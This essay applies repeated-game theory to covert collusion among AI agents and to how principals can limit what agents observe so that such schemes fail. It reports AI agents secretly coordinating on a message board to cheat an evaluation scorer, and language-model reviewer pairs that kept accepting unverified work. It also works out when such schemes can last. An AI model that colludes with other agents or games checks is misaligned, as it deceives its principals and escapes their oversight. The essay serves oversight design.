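# Designing what AI agents and their overseers can observe so that covert coordination breaks down

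## What a covert scheme needs in order to last

METR, an outside evaluation group, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 AI agents found a way to write to one another on a shared message board during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they used the board to organise joint attempts to cheat the evaluation's scorer.

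Economists have long studied secret cooperation, mostly among firms that fix prices or rig bids. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) applies the usual definition of collusion to AI: several actors coordinate to depart from prescribed rules and gain an advantage at others' expense. With AI agents, the loser is often the principal, meaning the person or organisation the agents are supposed to work for. Here, a scheme is a hidden arrangement among agents that benefits them at the principal's expense.

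Schemes are possible because the principal cannot see everything. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out that an agent works from its own limited window of text, which its supervisor may never read. The reasoning behind its answer may also be hidden. They borrow the terms "hidden information" and "hidden action" from economics. Hidden information is what an agent knows about itself before it gets the job, and hidden action is what it does afterwards that the principal cannot observe. Most of what follows concerns hidden action.

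Because their scheme is secret, the agents also cannot ask a court or the principal to enforce it. Only the expected responses of its partners hold each agent to the scheme, so keeping to it must be worthwhile in every period. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT lectures, gives the conditions for this kind of self-enforcement. The players must care enough about the future, they must have enough information for later rewards and punishments to depend on what each of them did, and the punishments must be ones that the punishers would actually carry out.

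### Two agents that cover for each other

Suppose two agents, A and B, write software for one company and review each other's work. Good work takes effort, so each would rather do poor work and have the other approve it as sound. Covering up a partner's poor work lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.5, perhaps because it has to fix the worst parts and vouch for the rest. Having its own poor work covered up raises an agent's payoff by 1.5, since it saves effort. The table gives one agent's payoff in a single period.

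| | Partner covers | Partner is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covers | 1 | −0.5 |
| Agent is honest | 1.5 | 0 |

A one-period interaction like this, with its players, their possible actions and the resulting payoffs, is a stage game. This one is well known in biology as the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) describes it as a game in which the donor gives up *c* to provide the recipient with a larger benefit *b*. In the cover-up example, *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5.

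An agent defects when it breaks the scheme, so from the company's side the defector is the honest reviewer. An agent that defects while its partner still covers for it gets 1.5 instead of 1, and this extra 0.5 is the temptation, *g*. The partner gets −0.5.

If the agents meet only once, the scheme fails, because each agent does better by reporting honestly whatever its partner does. An honest agent gets 1.5 instead of 1 if its partner covers for it, and 0 instead of −0.5 if its partner is honest. Both agents therefore report honestly and get 0, although each would have got 1 if they had covered for each other. The scheme can work only if the agents meet repeatedly, because each can then make its future help depend on whether its partner helps now.

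### What the agents can see

To punish a defection, an agent has to notice it. Game theorists sort repeated games by what players learn after each period. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees exactly what everyone did. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which may be noisy. In Wolitzky's example, firms each choose how much to produce and then observe a single market price, which depends on everyone's output and on random demand. Private monitoring is the general case, in which players may see different things. For example, each firm might observe only its own sales. Monitoring is imperfect whenever the signals leave some doubt about what the players did.

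In the running example, the company shows its agents only a team score, high or low, at the end of each period. A reviewer's refusal to cover makes a low score more likely, as does bad luck. Because the score pools both agents' work, nobody can tell from it whose work was flagged. This is public, imperfect monitoring. Agent A knows what it did, but the two agents share no signal that identifies a culprit, so any punishment they can coordinate on has to fall on both.

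An agent's own payoff gives it no extra evidence of a betrayal. The payoffs in the table are averages, and what an agent receives in a given period depends only on its own action and the team score, both of which it already knows. Wolitzky notes that one can construct such payoffs as long as the signals vary enough with the players' actions.

### How patient the agents must be

The scheme is easiest to sustain when both agents see everything, so that case comes first. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to this one. A payoff of 1 is worth δ now if it arrives next period, δ² if it arrives the period after that, and so on.

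Suppose each agent covers until it sees a defection and is honest forever after, a strategy known as grim trigger. An agent that keeps to the scheme gets 1 in every period, and the whole stream is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 1 + *g* at once and nothing later. Keeping to the scheme is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g*, which rearranges to δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

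With *g* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. At that value, all future periods of covering together are worth 0.5 today, which equals the temptation.

The threat is credible because once each agent expects the other to be honest, covering costs 0.5 and brings nothing back, so each does best by carrying out the punishment. The punishment does not have to be permanent. If both agents are honest for one period after a defection and then go back to covering, the defector loses δ, and the scheme holds for δ of at least 0.5. Two periods of punishment lower the requirement to about 0.37. Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024) contains a different construction, with randomised punishments, in which the threshold depends on the loss from being betrayed as well as the temptation to defect. Both are 0.5 in the example, and the threshold is again one third.

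A threshold of one third requires little patience. The general result behind this calculation is discouraging for anyone trying to prevent schemes. Under this result, known as the folk theorem, players who are patient enough and can see what the others do can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. MIT's *Game Theory with Engineering Applications* gives the precise version by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, which adds a technical condition ensuring that the group can single out each player for punishment. In the cover-up game, an agent can always secure 0 by being honest, so sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible split that leaves both above 0, including lopsided ones. For example, if A always covers and B covers two times in three, A averages 0.5 and B about 1.17.

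The theorem shows what can last but does not predict what will happen. Permanent honesty is an equilibrium at every δ, however close to 1. For human players, there is good evidence on how often cooperation occurs when it is possible. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects who played games of this type under perfect monitoring. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with the same payoffs as the running example. After 14 earlier games, the estimates are about 20% when δ is 0.105, 50% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.895. So even when δ is 0.5, well above one third, about half of the players are estimated not to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is robust to doubts about what the other player will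 do. A principal therefore gains something by creating such doubts, even where it cannot make the scheme impossible.

### What δ stands for in an AI agent

Software does not get impatient in the way a person does, so δ needs another interpretation. The most literal is the probability that the agents meet again. Experimenters use this interpretation with human subjects. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so players who care only about their total winnings treat the future as if they discounted it. A threshold of one third corresponds to an interaction that lasts one and a half rounds on average, and almost any standing team of agents interacts for longer than that.

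Rotating partners, the obvious remedy, helps less than one might hope. Suppose ten agents pair off at random each period and the work continues each time with probability 0.9. Any two agents meet, on average, in one period out of nine. If a betrayed agent refuses to cover for the defector from then on, the defector's expected loss is (1/9) × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 1, still twice the temptation. The pool would have to grow to twenty agents before the loss fell below 0.5. This calculation also assumes that agents don't tell each other about defections. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game in which no pair meets twice. Nobody helps in equilibrium if only the two parties see what happened, but if recipients truthfully report it to everyone, helping is sustainable once δ reaches *c*/*b*. With the running example's numbers, that is one third, the same threshold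 as without rotation.

A second meeting matters only if the agents remember the first, so δ also depends on memory. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with pairs of language-model agents that review each other's work. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log never fits into the short messages the agents can send, and the reward favours accepting anyway. Cahyono saved 45 histories in which a pair had started to accept unverified work, then resumed each one under changed conditions. After a notice that the reward had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the behaviour in every history. Deleting only the chat, only the private reflections or only the reasons given for verdicts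 failed to end it in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

This is better evidence about where a scheme is stored than about how patient agents are. Accepting usually earned an agent more than rejecting, whatever its partner did, so agents usually had no short-term reason to reject. Pairs that continued after being told the reward had stopped were hardly weighing future rewards.

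The replacement results matter more for a principal who plans to rely on resets. While the reward was off, replacing one member ended joint acceptance. With the reward still on, the pair resumed joint acceptance within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 for Gemini and all 15 for DeepSeek. When Cahyono replaced both members, joint acceptance resumed within five episodes in only 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 for Gemini, but again in every run for DeepSeek.

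A company may have to wipe its agents' memories often to break up a covert scheme. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the company wipes both agents' memories at random between periods. A punishment then lasts only until the next wipe. If the pair resumes covering right after a wipe, as DeepSeek's behaviour suggests some agents might, the effective discount factor is 0.9 times the chance of no wipe. That falls below one third only if the company wipes after more than 63% of periods. Rarer wipes would be worthwhile if the agents needed time to find the scheme again.

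Training may also affect how far ahead an agent looks. If an agent was rewarded only for the task at hand, the reward did not teach it to give something up now for a favour in the next task. It might still do so, so a short training horizon is a weak safeguard. A known end date has a firmer theoretical basis. Both agents defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Zhu and colleagues prove this for their game. An uncertain end does not have the same effect, since it only makes δ less than 1.

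It is doubtful that language models respond to δ as the theory requires. In *CoopEval* (2026), cooperation between agents in repeated games hardly changed with the probability of another round or the number of past rounds the agents could see. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as the chance of the game ending after each round rose to 75%, Google's Gemini turned to unconditional defection, as the theory predicts, but OpenAI's model turned to unconditional cooperation. Zhu and colleagues find that models built for reasoning follow the incentives more closely than chat models, which often cooperate when it is not in their interest. A designer can estimate δ from the deployment's schedule and memory settings, but should not assume that the agents act on it. The threshold is most informative about agents that respond to incentives, and more agents may do so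 as their reasoning improves.

### Internal and external monitoring

δ, *g* and the stage game are often hard for a principal to change. The work has to go on, agents need memory to be useful, and the value of being covered comes from the job itself. What the principal usually does control is who sees what.

Two kinds of monitoring affect, in opposite ways, whether a covert scheme lasts. Internal monitoring is what the agents in a scheme can learn about whether their partners keep to it, and external monitoring is what the principal can learn about whether a scheme exists. Drawing on research about human cartels, Idowu and colleagues say that stable collusion needs strong internal monitoring and a credible punishment, and that it thrives where regulators, auditors and the press watch poorly. The design problem is to weaken internal monitoring while strengthening external monitoring.

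Competition authorities already do some of this. In an open ascending auction, cartel members see one another's bids and can retaliate immediately, whereas in a sealed-bid auction a member can undercut the cartel's price and win the contract before the others know. Idowu and colleagues also describe a European Commission case against container shipping companies that had been publicly announcing future price increases. Without fining them, the Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, which removed a signal that the companies could read as easily as their customers could.

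The shipping case also shows why the two aims conflict. A company worried about its reviewers might publish every review to the whole team. The company would then see far more than before, but so would the agents, and the scheme would be back under perfect monitoring, where a δ of one third is enough to sustain it. A better arrangement sends the full review log to the company and only the team score to the agents. This works only if the agents have no side channel, such as a message board, for telling each other what they did, and if they are tempted to defect, which agents that share a goal might not be.

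Agent A sees only the team score, so it cannot tell whether a low score came from agent B defecting or from bad luck. If A punishes every low score, the scheme will eventually break down even if both agents keep to it. If A lets low scores pass, B can defect at little risk.

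## Noise in the signals the agents share

Price-fixing firms face the same dilemma when they cannot see one another's sales. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel can survive this if its members punish one another whenever the shared signal is bad enough, even though they know that nobody has defected.

### Why the agents punish bad luck

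As in Wolitzky's example, the firms in Green and Porter's model choose their output in secret and then all see one noisy market price. The cartel restricts output to keep the price high. A member that produces more than agreed earns more in that period and pushes the price down, but the others cannot tell whether extra output or weak demand lowered the price.

The members therefore agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its small share. When the price falls below it, all of them switch for a fixed number of periods to the output they would choose in a one-off game, then go back to restricting output. A firm considering overproducing has to weigh the extra profit against a higher chance of starting a price war. If the cartel has chosen the trigger and the length of the price war well, overproducing is unprofitable.

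So no firm overproduces, and every firm can work this out. When the price drops, they all know that demand was weak, and they start the price war anyway. If they didn't respond to the low price, any firm could overproduce from then on and blame weak demand, and restricting output would stop being worthwhile. The punishment is credible because during a price war each firm is already making its best one-off choice.

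Green and Porter argue that price wars can be part of how a healthy cartel works, though observers had usually read them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing. In Green and Porter's numerical example, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the cartel spends a fifth of its time in price wars. Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s were close to these numbers.

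The two reviewers can do the same with their team score. Suppose the score is low with probability *q* = 0.2 when both cover and *p* = 0.8 when one of them refuses, and δ = 0.9. If both agents are honest for one period after every low score, a defector expects to lose about 0.46 in future payoffs, which is slightly less than the temptation of 0.5, but two honest periods are enough to deter defection. The agents then cover for five periods on average before a low score interrupts them, so the company gets honest reviews in two periods out of seven even when the scheme works as intended. An audit during an honest spell could easily miss the scheme.

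Green and Porter's account applies when the group is stable, everyone sees the same imperfect signal, and members cannot punish one member without punishing the rest. A standing team with a pooled score fits this well. Economists have also used markets with these features to study Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning algorithm.

### What noise costs the scheme

Agents lose a lot by punishing bad luck, and the loss can be calculated exactly. Suppose both agents are meant to cover, they see each score immediately, and their punishments hurt both equally. Let *L* be the present value of the future payoff each agent loses when the score is low.

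A defection raises the chance of a low score from *q* to *p*, so it raises the defector's expected loss by (*p* − *q*)*L*. To deter it, this has to be at least as large as the temptation:

(*p* − *q*)*L* ≥ *g*.

Even when nobody defects, a low score still occurs with probability *q*, and each agent loses *qL* per period on average. The agents do best with the mildest punishment that works, *L* = *g*/(*p* − *q*). Their average payoff is then

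1 − *qL* = 1 − *gq*/(*p* − *q*) = 1 − *g*/(*p*/*q* − 1).

No symmetric scheme can do better, regardless of when or how long the agents punish. The formula does not contain δ. More patient agents can punish more harshly, but their patience does not make low scores rarer.

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, a low score is four times as likely after a defection, and the best payoff is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The agents must also have enough future payoff to lose. An average payoff of *v* from the next period onwards is worth δ*v*/(1 − δ) today, which must be at least *L*. Both *v* and *L* are about 0.83 here, so δ must be at least 0.5, compared with one third under perfect monitoring.

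Now suppose the company keeps the true score for itself and adds noise to the version the agents see. It flips the score with some fixed probability, showing high for low and low for high.

| Chance of a flip | *q* | *p* | *p*/*q* | Best average payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 2.85 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.13 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
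| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.63 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0 | none |

When the company flips a third of the scores, the agents gain nothing from the symmetric scheme. Their best payoff under it reaches zero when *p*/*q* equals 1 + *g*, which is 1.5 here, and below that ratio no amount of patience helps. The score still carries information at this point, since a low score is 1.5 times as likely after a defection as without one. But the agents would have to punish so often that they would do just as well by being honest from the start.

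The decline is also uneven. Raising the flip rate from zero to 10% lowers the agents' payoff by only about a tenth, while raising it from 20% to 30% lowers it by more than a third of a unit. A company that adds a little noise and sees no change in behaviour has learned little about what more noise would do. In a larger team, one agent's refusal usually moves a pooled score less, which pushes *p*/*q* towards 1 even without flipping.

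Michihiro Kandori proved a general version of this in 1992. If one public signal is a scrambled copy of another, then at any given δ, players who rely on the scrambled copy cannot reach any equilibrium payoff that they couldn't reach with the original. Flipping scores is a form of scrambling, so it cannot help the scheme, though it may not hurt it either. Kandori's result compares signals that all players see and that arrive at the same time, so it doesn't cover a company that shows different agents different information or changes the timing of what they see.

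### Signals that point to a culprit

Symmetric punishment harms the innocent agent as much as the guilty one. If a signal partly reveals who defected, the agents can aim the punishment at the likely defector.

Suppose the company publishes a separate noisy score for each reviewer, and A's is low. The agents can punish A by having A keep covering for B while B stops covering for A, instead of both turning honest. In each such period, A's payoff falls from 1 to −0.5 and B's rises from 1 to 1.5. Together they lose 1, or about 0.67 for each unit A loses. When both turn honest, they lose 2 for each unit A loses. A accepts the punishment because refusing would prolong it.

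Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that the folk theorem still holds under noisy public signals if players are patient enough (δ close enough to 1). Such players can reduce the waste to almost nothing.

The theorem requires each player's deviations to change the probabilities of the signals. For any two players, a deviation by one must also change those probabilities differently from a deviation by the other. The team score fails the second requirement, because a refusal by A and a refusal by B both raise the chance of a low score from 0.2 to 0.8. In the formal version of the condition, which also considers players who randomise, a score with two possible values is always too coarse for two agents with two actions each, but three values can be enough. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of one lemma, and Fudenberg, Levine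 and Maskin supplied a correct proof in *Erratum*.

Adding noise to individual scores only raises the patience that the scheme requires. If the company publishes separate scores and flips a third of them, A's score is low with probability 0.6 after A refuses and 0.4 otherwise. The symmetric scheme failed at the same ratio of 1.5 under a pooled score, but with separate scores, sufficiently patient agents can cover for each other nearly all the time. This holds for any flip rate below one half, the rate at which the scores carry no information.

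Agents with a pooled score can recover some of this by taking turns. If only A is supposed to cover this period, B is already doing what suits it best, so a low score counts against A alone, and A can make up for it with extra favours to B later. Very patient agents could average up to 0.5 each in this way, even with a third of the scores flipped. But taking turns works only if a second refusal still affects the score. Suppose two refusals produce a low score with probability 0.9 before any flips. With a third of the scores flipped, A's refusal raises the chance of a low score by only about three percentage points, and taking turns requires a δ of at least 0.94. A company can make this harder still by using a score that reacts to the first refusal and hardly at all to the second.

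### When a regulator published the discounts

In Denmark, an authority gave competitors an accurate signal about each of them. Until 1993, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete posted public list prices and then gave customers large confidential discounts, averaging around 25 to 30%. The Competition Council believed that buyers would bargain harder if they knew what others paid, so it began collecting invoice prices from 18 production sites and publishing them firm by firm.

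Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the reported grades rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2%. The change was sharpest around Aarhus, where the sampled firms had nearly the whole market and prices rose by 20 to 25% between April and July 1994. Before publication took hold, firms' prices had varied by up to 30% around the mean. By the end of the period, they varied by 2 to 4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

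The timing fits the theory. The Council released the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July, so by July each firm had reliable figures on its rivals' discounts for two quarters. A firm that secretly gives a discount is defecting from high prices, and publication revealed both the discount and the firm that gave it. Prices rose even though the figures came out about three months late.

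Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and the price of cement fell. These checks make a cost or capacity explanation unlikely, but Albaek and colleagues could not make the comparison that would settle the matter, because they had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing. The Council stopped publishing at the end of 1996.

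The industry's trade association probably could not have done the same job. A firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, so the other firms would not have trusted its reports without costly checks, but they could believe the Council's figures. Similarly, when an AI team's principal publishes verified records of who did what, agents that could not rely on one another's word can rely on those records.

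### Reports that arrive in batches

Delaying internal monitoring to weaken it, for example by having the company release scores weekly instead of daily, can backfire badly if the agents are patient.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes: players become more patient, they act more often, or they learn the results sooner. Under perfect monitoring, the three are equivalent. Under imperfect monitoring, more patience always helps cooperation, but acting more often and learning sooner both hurt it when the players are patient.

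When 30% of the scores were flipped, the best symmetric payoff was only 0.21. Suppose the company now releases the scores in batches of five, and the agents punish only if all five are low. If both agents always cover, all five scores are low with probability 0.38⁵, which is less than 1%. A single refusal makes five low scores 1.63 times as likely, whichever period it occurs in.

Because the punishment is so rare, it has to be severe. An agent must stand to lose about 100 units of future payoff, and the agents need a δ of about 0.992 to have that much to lose. The expected cost of punishing bad luck comes to 0.79 per batch, which is exactly what it cost per period before. One threat now deters refusals in all five periods, so the cost per period falls to 0.16 and the limit on the payoff rises to 0.84. With batches of *T* periods, the formula becomes

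1 − *g*/[*T*(*p*/*q* − 1)].

Batches of five also make the scheme work again when the company flips a third of the scores. For very patient agents, its value rises from zero to as much as 0.8.

Less patient agents can use a milder rule. If they punish whenever at least three of the five scores are low, the scheme with 30% flips works when δ is at least about 0.93, and the limit is about 0.65. Summarising the batch does not solve the company's problem either, because agents who learn only whether most of the scores were low can still follow this rule.

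The delay helps the agents because they do not know how the batch is going. If they saw each score at once, they would know after a single high score that the rule of five lows could no longer apply, and they would be free to refuse for the rest of the batch. So if the company has to release every score, patient agents gain less from immediate release than from delayed release. If the company instead releases only one randomly chosen score from each batch of five, the limit drops back to 0.21, because a refusal in any one period has only a one-in-five chance of affecting what the agents see.

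In a 2007 model by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz, firms see a noisy market price and adjust their output in response. As the time between adjustments shrinks to zero, collusion becomes impossible. The price over a very short interval is almost all noise, so each decision to punish suspected cheating rests on very weak evidence.

Suppose one refusal raises the chance of a low team score from 0.5 to 0.8. That ratio of 1.6 is just enough to sustain covering when *g* is 0.5. Now suppose each period is split into four parts, with a new decision and a new score in each. Each part contains a quarter of the effect of refusing but half of the random variation, so a refusal raises the chance of a low score by roughly 0.15 instead of 0.3. The ratio falls to 1.3, which is too low to sustain covering.

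Whether the scheme survives frequent play depends on the kind of evidence the agents see. Suppose they see customer complaints instead of a score, and a refusal makes complaints four times as frequent. Then a complaint is about four times as likely after a refusal, however short the period, so the scheme can survive. If they see praise that becomes less frequent after a refusal, the bad signal is the absence of praise. Praise is almost always absent in a short period, so its absence reveals almost nothing. Pearce and colleagues found this contrast between bad news and good news in their model. It suggests that a principal should be more careful about sharing incident reports with its agents than about sharing running averages or commendations.

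Frequent play also no longer prevents collusion if the agents can identify the defector. Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, proved a folk theorem for players who act continuously and see a noisy public signal. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's firms, by contrast, see only a price that depends on their total output, so they cannot tell which of them produced too much.

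### Letting the evidence build up

Agents can accumulate evidence over many signals and punish a partner only when that evidence is strong, as in a statistical test, instead of reacting to each signal. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) develops strategies of this kind.

Players may agree to randomise. For instance, an agent might be expected to cover in two thirds of all periods and refuse in the rest. The others see each action but not the probabilities behind it, so a single refusal doesn't show that the agent has broken the agreement. Instead, they test whether its record fits the agreed probabilities, and if the test rejects this, they punish forever. The test may lead them to punish a loyal agent, or it may take too long to catch a disloyal one.

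One version of the test runs continuously. After each action, the players multiply a running total by the slightly smoothed frequency with which the agent has chosen that action so far, divided by the agreed probability. If the agent is loyal, the total seldom grows large. With two players and a 5% limit on the chance of ever punishing wrongly, they punish when the total reaches 40. An agent that should refuse a third of the time but always refuses brings the total to 40.5 after five refusals, so its partner catches it in the fifth period. If it refuses half of the time instead, the test needs roughly a hundred periods to catch it.

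Agents must be more patient to sustain the scheme when detection is slow. Capitaine and colleagues show that the condition on the discount factor δ becomes a condition on δ raised to the power of the expected detection time. If a plain scheme needs a δ of 0.5, the agents need about 0.87 when detection takes five periods and about 0.993 when it takes a hundred. Small deviations take longest to detect but bring little gain, so the strategies allow them and the result is only an approximate equilibrium.

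Another weakness of the continuous test is that its guarantee covers only agents that deviate in the same way in every period. An agent could behave well for a long time, then use that record to hide later deviations. Capitaine and colleagues therefore offer a second version that divides time into blocks and judges each one separately, so an old record gives no protection. This version works against any pattern of deviation, but it gives no overall limit on wrongful punishment, because the small risk in each block adds up over an endless series of blocks.

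All of this assumes the players can see whose actions they are testing. Keeping a tally does not let two reviewers exceed the limit that applies when they see a pooled score at once, because that limit already covers symmetric rules that depend on the whole history of scores. A tally might still help agents that ignore small or complicated gains from defecting. How many language-model agents do this is an empirical question.

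### Reviewers who trade favours

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) uses a tally of this kind in a model of academic peer review, then disrupts that tally. At large computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review. Some use social media to find strangers who will bid on their paper and inflate its score in return for the same favour. The paper examines how such a bargain can last.

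Authors always see their reviews, so an author can easily catch a colluding partner who was assigned the paper and scored it honestly. But bids are secret, so if the conference doesn't assign the partner, the author can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid. Xing and Brian compare this to Green and Porter's cartel, because a pair that never punishes a missed assignment gives its members a reason to stop bidding.

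In their model, a pair ends the relationship after the partner goes unassigned for *k* rounds in a row. *k* must be large enough to avoid breaking up too many loyal pairs, but small enough to stop a partner from taking favours for too long without returning them. Xing and Brian simulate colluders who hide their bids among genuine ones, spread them around a ring of partners and manipulate the text-matching scores that also guide assignment. These colluders' collusive bids lead to an assignment with probability 0.673. At that rate, the workable values of *k* lie between 2.06 and 5.96, so a pair could use three, four or five rounds.

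Then the conference randomises some of its assignments by capping the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The success rate of a collusive bid falls to 0.311. The pair must now wait at least 6.19 rounds to avoid punishing bad luck too often, but no more than 5.42 rounds to avoid encouraging free riding, so no value of *k* satisfies both conditions. Honest assignments still keep 96.8% of the match quality they would have had without the cap.

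This works because the cap makes a missing assignment weaker evidence of a withheld bid. A partner who does not bid is almost never assigned, so without the cap a missing assignment is about three times as likely after a withheld bid as after a genuine one. With the cap, it is only about 1.45 times as likely. Others had already proposed randomised assignment because it makes each collusive bid less likely to succeed. Xing and Brian add that it hinders partners from checking on each other. They recommend that conferences publish the cap, since partners will keep trusting a missing assignment as evidence unless they know it could easily be bad luck.

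The empty range is less decisive than it seems, because the lower limit on *k* assumes that a pair accepts at most a 10% chance of bad luck ending a loyal relationship. Under the cap, a loyal partner has about a 16% chance of going unassigned five times in a row, so a pair that tolerates this risk can use five rounds and continue. The numbers also come from a simulation in which Xing and Brian assumed the value of an acceptance, the penalty for getting caught and the partners' patience, because no conference publishes data on them.

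Xing and Brian also consider only rules that end the relationship for good. A missing assignment points to one partner, so the pair could respond more mildly, such as by withholding one favour. Under Fudenberg and colleagues' theorem, this kind of identification allows patient players to cooperate despite noise. Randomised assignment makes trading favours slower and less reliable, but partners who expect to meet at many future conferences might still find it worthwhile.

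## How much information a group needs to keep its members in line

The *p*/*q* bound and Xing and Brian's empty range each apply only to certain kinds of punishment. A company that wants to be sure a scheme will fail needs limits that apply to every strategy. Economists have derived several such limits from the observation that an agent keeps to the scheme only if refusing to cover would lower its future payoff, and that refusing can lower it only by changing what the others see.

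### When one agent barely affects the signal

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this effect with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Suppose one player changes its action and the others don't. Let *P* and *P′* be the probabilities of some event in the signals, such as a low score, before and after the change. The signals are (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every player and every event,

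*P* ≤ exp(ε) × *P′* + γ,

and the same holds with *P* and *P′* swapped. When ε is small, exp(ε) is about 1 + ε, so an ε of 0.01 lets one player change the probability of an event by about 1% of its value. γ allows a further change in absolute terms.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the theorem is that in any period of an equilibrium, no player could gain more than

η = (ε + γ) × δ/(1 − δ)

by deviating in that period. A scheme whose members have to resist a larger temptation cannot be an equilibrium.

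The proof compares what an agent gains now by refusing to cover with what it loses later. In a per-period average, the current period has weight 1 − δ and all later periods together have weight δ. Refusing gains the agent *g* now, which adds (1 − δ)*g* to the average. The refusal affects its later payoffs only through the signals the others see. Those payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the refusal doesn't change the probability of any event by much, so their expected value falls by at most ε + γ. This lowers the average by at most δ(ε + γ). The scheme holds only if the loss is at least as large as the gain.

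In the cover-up example, *g* is 0.5, and agents that always share the proceeds equally have future payoffs between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.95, δ/(1 − δ) is 19, so the theorem rules out an agent that covers every time only if ε + γ is below 0.5/19, or about 0.026. An agent that covers only occasionally gives up less, so it is harder to rule out. To keep agents from covering more than a tenth of the time, the company would have to reduce ε + γ to about 0.0026.

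This standard is hard to meet for a team of two. With ε set to zero, γ for the team score is *p* − *q*, which is 0.6 without flips. The company would have to flip about 48% of the scores to bring γ down to 0.026, which would make the score almost useless. Symmetric schemes fail once a third of the scores are flipped, but the theorem does not establish whether other schemes, such as taking turns, survive between that rate and 48%.

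The limit becomes useful as the group grows. Suppose the company shows a team of *n* agents what one randomly chosen member did each period. Each agent's action then affects what the team sees with probability 1/*n*, so ε is 0 and γ is 1/*n*, and the theorem rules out steady covering once the team has more than 38 members. The limit is exact in this case, because if everyone turns honest for good after seeing a refusal, a refuser expects to lose 19/*n*, which is at least 0.5 as long as *n* is no more than 38. Pai and colleagues show that other signals weaken in a similar way. For instance, in a market where firms see only a noisy price, one firm's influence on the price shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of firms, though it is still large with five or ten firms.

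Differential privacy has a practical advantage over other measures of noise because its parameters add up across signals. If the agents see two signals, the combined ε is at most the sum of the signals' separate ε values, and the same holds for γ. Nothing the agents do with the signals afterwards can raise the total. A company can therefore treat 0.026 as a budget for everything that reaches its agents, including dashboards, error messages and customer ratings. The theorem also covers agents that see different signals, as long as all their signals together stay within the budget.

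### Trading precision against patience

Pai and colleagues bound the incentive in each period separately. Agents could put most of their threat on any one period, for instance by agreeing to end the scheme if that period's score is low, so each period's bound has to allow for this. But they can't do this for all periods at once, so Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, get a tighter bound by averaging over the whole relationship.

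When δ = 0.99, the agents look roughly 100 periods ahead, and they might punish if there are too many low scores in 100 periods. The number of low scores varies by chance, with a standard deviation of four or five. A single score therefore changes the outcome only about one time in ten, even if the threshold for punishment is close to the expected count. An agent that refuses once is unlikely to cause a punishment, however severe it is.

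Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit is

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how far a deviation shifts the probabilities of the signals, compared with how much the signals vary anyway. For a score with two values it is (*p* − *q*)²/[*q*(1 − *q*)], which is 2.25 for the team score without flips and 0.17 when the company flips a third of the scores. Payoff variance matters because agents under threat must sometimes suffer the punishment. If their payoffs never varied, the signals would have no consequences, and nothing would deter the agents from deviating.

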